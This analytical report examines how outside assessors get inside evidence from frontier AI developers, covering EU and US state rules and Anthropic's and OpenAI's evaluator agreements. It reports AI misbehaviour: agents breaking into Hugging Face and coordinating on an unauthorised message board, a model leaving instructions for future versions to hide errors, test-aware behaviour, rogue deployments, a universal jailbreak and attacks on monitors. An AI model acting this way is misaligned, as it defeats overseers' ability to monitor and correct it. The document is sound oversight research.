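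Under the recitals, the platform should share information about its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and any analysis it has made of its risks. It should also explain who makes decisions, how it structures its data and how its algorithms affect one another. The auditor can ask for anything else it needs at any time, and the platform should provide it without undue delay. This can include databases, test environments, interviews, premises and records held by contractors. The platform should not use its contract with the auditor to influence which tests the auditor runs.

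An auditor needs the documents before it chooses its methods. It has to estimate where it is most likely to reach a wrong conclusion, and to do that it must know where the company's controls are weak. In the "80 per cent detection" example, an assessor who received the queue data on the first day would concentrate on the queue instead of spending three weeks attacking the monitor.

The Digital Services Act's audit rule seems to be the closest existing rule to pre-disclosure, but it only ensures that auditors get evidence before they reach their conclusions. The platform can act before the audit, so it could redesign its recommendation algorithm in March and explain the change to an auditor in the autumn. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform publishes the audit report three months after the audit ends. The maximum fine for breaching the Digital Services Act is 6 per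 cent of worldwide annual turnover, twice the percentage that the AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

An AI version of the rule would be fairly easy to write. It would require the developer to hand over its monitoring coverage, safeguard tests, known gaps and incident records before the assessor designs its tests. Legislators would still have to add a date tied to the developer's decisions.

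### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. The act's main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

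The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, published the required reports with its releases, and sent the state summaries of any assessments it made of risks from internal use. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The framework has to cover how the developer reviews risks when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. An auditor could therefore examine a decision about internal use that the public never heard of, but only after the developer had made it.

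Auditors must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. If a developer's framework relied on monitoring, this would plausibly cover the monitoring logs. But the Act doesn't establish who decides what is necessary if the auditor and developer disagree, and it isn't clear that "materials" includes interviews or access to live systems. The developer may also make auditors work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Tracing hundreds of flags through a review queue without notes seems impractical.

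The audits happen once a year, so a developer might release a model in January that breaches its own framework and not hear about it from the auditor until December, after releasing two more. The prospect of an audit may still make the developer more careful in January, particularly because it must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. The published copy can leave out trade secrets and security details. The state also receives the redacted copy, and DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report.

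The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit done is a violation. The Act does not separately list refusing to show the auditor a particular log, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without the required access does not satisfy the Act. The penalties are small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more, so complying the first time could cost a developer as much as the penalty, or even more.

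Illinois also requires a large developer to publish certain information before or when it releases a new model. The developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. It can comply without involving a third party or publishing anything before launch day. Using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment under the Act, so it doesn't trigger this requirement. Instead, the developer sends the state summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

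### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resemble the Illinois law, except that neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York amended the RAISE Act after the governor signed it, bringing it close to California's text. Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and, by the time of release, summaries of their risk assessments. Without an audit requirement, an assessor in either state gets inside evidence only if the developer agrees to provide it.

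California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their Acts, while California has no comparable clause. In all three states, the attorney general is responsible for seeking civil penalties.

California has since tried to improve the supply of auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, called SB 813 a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. However, the bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly disclaims any requirement for developers to hire an assessor or undergo an audit.

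SB 813 requires a state agency to work out, by 1 January 2028, how to recognise competent "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, their independence from the companies they assess and how they manage conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

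SB 813 gives a recognised organisation no right to see anything, so the organisation will depend on what its client chooses to show it. The law does give developers a mild reason to commission audits, though less reason to want very searching ones. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

No federal law adds an audit requirement to these state laws. In July 2026, DLA Piper described the Illinois requirement as the only one of its kind in American AI law. It also noted that a bipartisan pair of federal legislators had circulated a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act". The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary. If Congress passes an audit law at least as strict as Illinois's, the Illinois Act would let the state accept compliance with the federal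 rules instead.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer is willing to grant it. Charnock and colleagues collected the wording of developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic provides for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer is least likely to consider an assessment feasible when it is behind schedule or suspects that the assessor will find a problem.

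Competition makes this worse, because a developer that waits four weeks for an assessor may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A mandate that binds them equally removes much of that disadvantage. Other industries already have on-site inspectors, including nuclear power, banking and meat production, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Cost is the weakest objection to auditing large developers. A basic audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 per cent of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. Staff time may be a bigger problem, since the few engineers who understand a company's monitoring would have to explain it to auditors instead of fixing it. Delay could be a bigger problem still. If a developer releases a major update every eight weeks, a 20-day evaluation before each release takes up half of every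 cycle. That may be one reason legislators find annual audits easier to pass, but annual audits give the least scrutiny per change to the developers who change their models fastest.

The objection that standards are immature is more serious. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for financial statements, but not for deciding whether an agent monitor is good enough, so a developer can shop around for an undemanding auditor. Illinois sensibly forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

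Auditing a company against a framework it wrote creates a related problem. If the company promises to monitor all internal agents, an auditor can check that against the logs, but almost any level of monitoring would satisfy a promise of "appropriate" monitoring. A mandate might therefore encourage developers to make vaguer promises. The platform rules have a similar problem because auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, although auditors can add comments on those benchmarks to an otherwise positive conclusion.

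California is defining what makes an auditor competent before requiring anyone to hire one, whereas Illinois requires audits first and leaves the profession to develop in response. Illinois auditors may use California's criteria, which are due the day the Illinois duty begins. I expect some poor audits in the first year or two under either approach, but the Illinois approach at least gives assessors practice and developers a reason to keep good records.

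Developers also worry about trade secrets, since an assessor on site might see the design of an unreleased model and later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising and vetting assessors, limiting what they can take away, and requiring them to wait before joining a rival. They also note that an assessment might uncover misconduct and expose the developer to lawsuits. That risk explains why developers want clear rules about publication, though from the public's point of view it is hardly a reason to have fewer assessments.

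The case for a mandate seems stronger than the case against it, at least for the largest companies. The lack of standards is a good reason not to ask auditors for sweeping verdicts that a model is safe, but a much weaker reason to deny them the logs. A legislature could require developers to hand over a defined set of records before release and ask auditors to report only what they could and could not conclude from them.

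### The rules compared

Only Appendix 3.5 of the European Code and Annex VII of the AI Act are designed to give an outside assessor evidence before release. The Code's model report and the American transparency reports can arrive on launch day. Platform audits and Illinois audits are annual, and the Commission has no fixed timetable for using its powers. SB 813 and AB 1405 don't require developers to undergo an audit.

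| Rule | Who must disclose | What | To whom | By when | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, model report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Risk justification, evaluation results, external reports | AI Office | By release; full report up to 15 business days later | None in the Code; AI Act fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million if the company breaches the Act |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | The same signatories, with exceptions | Model access, relevant training data, past test results | Independent external evaluators | **Before release**; 20 business days suggested | As above |
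| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents, other information, access to the model | Commission, AI Office or appointed experts | When the Commission asks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Providers of some high-risk systems | Technical documentation, data and, as a last resort, the trained model | Notified body | **Before sale**; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No certificate; 3% of turnover or €15 million for unlawful sale |
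| EU platform audits | Very large platforms and search engines | Internal controls, benchmarks, risk analyses, then anything else necessary | Independent auditor | Before audit work starts; audit at least once a year | 6% of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315, audit | Large frontier developers | All materials reasonably necessary | Independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
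| Illinois SB 315, transparency report | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk assessments and third-party involvement | The public | Before or at release | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public | Summaries before or at release | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public | Summaries before or at release, from 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
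| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer | Nothing from developers; the laws concern auditors' standards and registration | Not applicable | SB 813 criteria due by January 2028 | None for declining an audit |

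## What have AI companies agreed to show assessors?

The law requires little before release, so assessors mostly see internal evidence because a company has agreed to show it. Some of these commitments are policy wording that the company can change at any time. Others are signed contracts that name the assessor, the systems and sometimes the staff involved. Until autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI relied mainly on policy wording and arrangements for particular jobs. Then, about a month apart, both announced agreements to let assessors work inside the company.

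### Safety frameworks and risk reports

The weakest commitments are in the companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing serious risks. Anthropic promises outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", but neither gives a date. A developer can claim to have kept either promise if it invites an assessor a month after launch, or if it considers inviting one and decides not to.

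The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body to which both companies belong, uses similar language. It says that a company's own staff assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough, and that outsiders can help with both "where appropriate", by confirming the company's claims or by adding expertise it lacks. A company that needs a biologist to finish its own assessment has a reason to bring one in early, but a company that only wants a finished claim confirmed can easily wait until the model is on sale.

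Anthropic has a more regular practice of outside review. It publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, and METR and SecureBio review parts of them. The reviewers see more than the public does, but their reviews have tended to come late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an unredacted version of the report on that model, which METR received with other materials on 3 March. METR's review of a different part of Anthropic's case, about the danger of its models automating AI research, followed on 8 May.

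The pattern was similar in the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR had tested the model before the launch but had not yet published its view of Anthropic's latest argument about risk. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, its two reviews of the August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, seven and nine weeks after the end of August.

Publication dates make the delay look somewhat worse than it is, because Anthropic can hear METR's criticisms before the public does. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. METR's feedback could improve the written case for Claude Opus 4.6, but customers had been using the model since February.

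For its November report, METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic could consider METR's conclusions before releasing those models.

### The promises of September

Companies made much broader promises after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces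 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Breaking such a promise may embarrass a chief executive, but an assessor would struggle to enforce it. The phrase "employee-like" is also vague, because a receptionist and a head of alignment research are both employees but see very different information.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". CNBC (2026) reported that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC also found that the promises made that month left open who would pay the assessors, how much they would see and to whom they would report. A company could probably satisfy the Accord's clause with an annual review of its paperwork, done after all of that year's releases.

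Assessors proposed their own terms. In its open letter on minimum conditions, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for much more than tests of a finished model. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Neither document binds any company, but both are useful for judging the contracts that followed because the people who wrote them would have to do the assessments.

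### Anthropic's agreements with METR, Accenture and SecureBio

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its systems. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. This is close to access parity as Charnock and colleagues define it, because Anthropic has specified which employees' access the assessors should match.

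Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits to assessors. Withholding architecture is the hardest to justify. Suppose a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads written reasoning would then catch less, and an assessor who didn't know about the design might overrate the monitor. Anthropic worries about leaks, since assessors may also work for its competitors. Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason, which leaves Anthropic to judge whether a reason qualifies.

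METR accepted a restriction that a normal employee wouldn't face. The six team members work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but presumably makes it harder for the team to ask a colleague about something odd in the logs.

Anthropic said evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The access should cover how it trained its models and how its safeguards work. Few assessors are likely to meet all four requirements, and Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. An assessor in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An assessor in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. Only METR has reached the highest tier, which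 adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access.

The agreement with Accenture is larger and less clearly defined. Each company committed at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic calls this embedded evaluation, but by mid-October it was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the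 work, which is hard to reconcile with its requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. In a post that CNBC quoted, the company said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each assessor has its own subject and receives whatever OpenAI agrees it needs to study that subject. This can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

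The initial work focuses on training and internal use. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* notes that audits had usually taken place after a developer finished a model, shortly before its release.

| Assessor | Task | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff |
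| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR, alignment | Look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run only |
| METR, monitoring | Test the company's monitors again | Monitoring systems | Agreement still preliminary in November |
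| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can sample records from the largest such run and decide for itself what to investigate. If it notices strange behavior at one checkpoint, it can look for that behavior at others and design experiments to bring it out, without first asking OpenAI to change the question it is investigating.

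Goodfire's role looks less like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Its researchers will mainly help OpenAI make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The arrangement may still give outsiders an unusually deep view of how a closed model works. Engineers who receive findings during training can also change a run sooner than they could if they waited for a public report, so Goodfire may influence some decisions more than a more independent assessor would.

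Some of these arrangements were less settled than others in November. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct the two assessments with METR, and Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo and OpenAI agreed what Apollo would test before it saw the evidence. Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it aligned or under human control:

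1. Training did not give the models an incentive to engage in subversion.
2. Demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

This works much like registering a hypothesis before a medical trial. If Apollo finds in its second month that an internal agent tried to disable a monitor, OpenAI can't reply that the assessment covered only released products. Nor can Apollo replace a dull question with a more newsworthy one. Apollo has also promised to report the questions it could not assess, so readers should be able to tell an unanswered question from a reassuring answer.

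The claims depend on one another. If Apollo finds no attempt at subversion in the records of internal use, that is good evidence for the third claim only if an attempt would have left traces, which is roughly the fourth claim. The second claim has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Apollo and OpenAI found earlier that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, according to UA.News.

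A single clear counterexample could refute the first three claims, but four months of searching can only make them more plausible. Apollo's access also covers only agreed models and periods, so the choice of models could decide the result. OpenAI had already reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If the agreement covers that model, Apollo will have to explain why training did not encourage those instructions before it can accept the first claim. If it doesn't, Apollo could correctly accept the claim for the models it examined, so readers would need to know which models those were.

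METR's alignment assessment avoids part of this problem by specifying where to look without limiting what to look for, but its results may be harder to turn into a verdict on any particular claim. It would make sense for a company to commission both kinds of work if it wanted to find problems it hadn't thought of and get a clear answer about the ones it had.

### Does OpenAI's access resemble an employee's?

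Much of the criticism of OpenAI's terms was about contact with its staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also said none could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI must approve them.

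An engineer might know that the queue of flags backs up at weekends. If she isn't on the approved list and contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. She might reasonably decide not to make contact, particularly since two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they were dismissed for communicating with assessors. OpenAI disputes this.

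OpenAI responds that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to talk to employees not yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

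Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the 12 September pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* likewise quotes the company linking the work to the Accord. The Accord is much easier to satisfy, since it calls for a partnership with an outside assessor, while Altman had promised employee-level access.

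The critics seem right about the promise, since OpenAI's own researchers don't need permission to talk to a colleague. But the missing access matters more for some assessments than for others. METR can learn a lot about a training run without reading Slack, because most of the evidence is in the checkpoints and transcripts. Slack would be much more useful for finding out whether staff act on flags, or discovering a problem that nobody thought to mention in the contract.

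### Four ways to time access

A developer can give an assessor access case by case, at regular intervals, when a particular event occurs, or continuously. The invented developer described earlier called an assessor three weeks before a release, when its agents were already working inside the company. Each of these arrangements would have brought the assessor in at a different time.

Under ad hoc access, a company invites an assessor for a particular job. Most outside testing has worked this way, including the tests OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 in areas such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. The results can arrive before release, but the company chooses the date and may change the system after the test. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around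 the safeguards across many kinds of request.

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The Institute therefore had good evidence about safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the ones it released. An ad hoc agreement would work better if it reserved time for a second test after repairs.

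The Apollo and Transluce pilots are also temporary, although the assessors will see far more than a model's answers. A four-month stay should cover many decisions about training and internal use. After that, outsiders will have no better view of OpenAI's decisions than they had before, unless OpenAI extends the agreement.

With periodic access, whether evidence arrives in time depends on the review dates. Suppose assessors review the invented developer every February and August, and it gives its agents access to production code in March. The assessors will not learn about the change until August, and if they take as long as METR did in 2026, the public will read about it in October or November. The advantage of periodic access is that the company cannot avoid review by keeping a model private. METR also prepared a private report for each company that took part in its periodic risk assessment,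 so a company could act on criticism before the public report appeared.

Event-triggered access can give assessors evidence before a decision, provided the trigger comes first. For example, a contract might require the developer to open its records before it uses a new model internally. In the invented case, the assessor would then have arrived before the agents started. A contract triggered only by an incident would have brought the assessor in too late to prevent it. The agreements announced in October and November do not appear to include a trigger tied to an upcoming decision.

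Only continuous access might let an assessor learn of a decision that nobody thought to list as a trigger. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to having it. But an assessor can have the evidence in time and still not have read it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

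Adding people will be difficult. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the team at Anthropic already uses more than 12 per cent of them. Putting a team of six at each company that signed the White House Accord would require 36 people, most of METR's staff.

A small resident team could manage better if the developer also had to warn it about important decisions. If six people learned on Monday that agents would get access to production code the following week, they could set other work aside and read the records relevant to that change. They would still need an agreed minimum time for this review, because the announced terms cover what assessors can see and publish, and do not appear to require either company to wait for their answer.

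## What happened when assessors were given inside evidence?

METR carried out most of the published assessments that used evidence from inside AI companies, so the record so far mostly reflects one nonprofit's work with the developers willing to cooperate. METR accepts free access and computing credits from developers but no payment, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

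METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 dates from a time when developers shared little beyond the model. The decision at stake was the release, and METR tested the model beforehand. OpenAI also gave METR assurances about matters that testing could not establish. METR could use these statements in its argument but had no records to check them against, and its tests would not necessarily have revealed a false one. In cases since then, METR has seen more of the evidence for itself, though usually later relative to the decision.

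### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might have in future. The two reviews that METR published in spring 2026 are more informative. Both concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released before METR gave its view.

The first, in March, was about sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other non-public material. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had mostly presented the evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was over how likely Anthropic's alignment tests were to catch a misaligned model. METR worried that the model might behave better when it suspected it was being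 tested.

The effect could be large. Suppose a set of tests catches a misaligned model 90 per cent of the time when the model believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If the model recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the catch rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. A clean result would then be very weak evidence that the model was safe, however carefully the developer had reported it. METR would have needed new experiments to settle this disagreement, because no document, including the unredacted report, records how the model would have behaved if it had suspected nothing.

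Anthropic changed its report during the review. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published a separate document on each.

METR's second review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR again received non-public material, and could also use what it had learned during an earlier review. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about its staff's use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because it had a small sample and coarse questions, and because METR had found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

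METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. This is like reporting a unanimous no from a survey of 20 people when 19 answered no and one left the question blank. The error was small and there is no reason to think it was deliberate, but an outsider is unlikely to find such an error without the underlying answers.

METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on whether a model could fully automate research, when a model might speed research up considerably well before then. If AI lets a team work twice as fast, dangerous capabilities could arrive in half the time, even though every project still needs people. A survey limited to whether the model can replace a researcher would miss this speedup.

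METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own evaluation results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

An assessor who had to give an opinion before the release could not have pointed to months of uneventful public use. If Anthropic had asked METR for a verdict on the same report then, METR might well have said the case was inadequate. Anthropic would then have had to gather better evidence, wait, or release the model over an assessor's objection, a choice it did not face because the review came after the release.

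METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and allowed for the changes in its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The assessors still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. They recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

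In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's criticism in the spring may have contributed to that, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it did. METR reviewed the August report in the autumn and found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat reported.

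### Four companies and one questionnaire

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. METR (2025) had planned to assess whole companies regularly and combine the results into a picture of the industry. The four companies took part in the first round in February and March 2026, and METR published the results in May.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, answers to a detailed questionnaire, and information about how quickly AI was improving. The assessment was not tied to a particular decision.

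In a June progress report, METR (2026) described collecting cases of misbehaviour from published documents, its own tests and private reports by companies. It compared incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and what the agent had done to avoid detection.

The main finding concerned rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without the developer's knowledge or permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, for instance to acquire more computing power. But the models were still very bad at key parts of the process, so this did not show that they could have escaped control for long.

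A shared questionnaire has an advantage over a review of one company's risk report because the developer doesn't choose which subjects to discuss. If three companies answer a question and the fourth doesn't, the assessor can ask why.

The weakness is that companies can report only what they know. If all four sincerely say that their monitors cover nearly all agent activity, but each has overlooked the same kind of activity, their answers will agree and still be wrong. METR partly made up for this with its own tests of the models and evidence from one exercise inside Anthropic. It had not tested the other three companies' monitoring in the same way.

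The participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so a company might have acted on METR's private criticism without the public learning of it. There is no public list of any changes the four companies made in response.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In a small pilot exercise, METR employee David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and attacked some of the company's systems for monitoring its agents and keeping them secure. Anthropic had described many of these systems in the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, so METR was reviewing the company's written claims and testing some of the systems they covered in the same month.

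According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and commented on his work throughout. Still, the pilot covered only a subset of the systems, and one person could not have tried every line of attack in three weeks.

Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time METR published its account. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the sabotage report's main claims.

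That last judgment is somewhat reassuring about the written report. An attacker with inside access found things Anthropic didn't know, but those findings did not overturn its overall case. The pilot was still more useful to Anthropic in one respect than either review of its reports, because it gave engineers specific faults to repair. A criticism such as "the alignment assessment may not be sensitive enough", by contrast, could take months of research to address.

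Again, no decision depended on the result. Anthropic was already using the monitors to watch agents at work, and it did not have to fix anything before continuing. Rein also left behind records of agents carrying out covert attacks and a small test set for generating attack ideas. Anthropic could use such material to check later versions of its monitors, so the pilot may still help with decisions that nobody was considering in March.

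### The investigation at OpenAI

The fullest public account of assessors working with inside evidence comes from the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

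The decisions that led to the incident had already been made, but OpenAI was still investigating it and still had to decide what to repair. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answered seven questions they had agreed with the company on 29 July. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions or collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, had contributed to their misbehaviour.

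#### After the first visit

The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided around 200 further transcripts and a copy of the full board. The board had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. But the full copy arrived late on 31 July, the last day of the visit.

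In their draft report of 1 August, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. They had spoken to about eight researchers and read some alarming transcripts, but they didn't know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or how much was missing. If the company had kept to the original plan, the investigation would have ended there.

On 3 August the assessors sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data that would let them check whether they had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. They also offered to continue without it, provided they could state the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take substantially longer.

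#### After the second visit

The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August, mainly to learn more about the data they had. OpenAI explained that it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find striking examples but a poor way to learn what the whole group of agents was doing, because it might miss an agent that organised others without touching Hugging Face.

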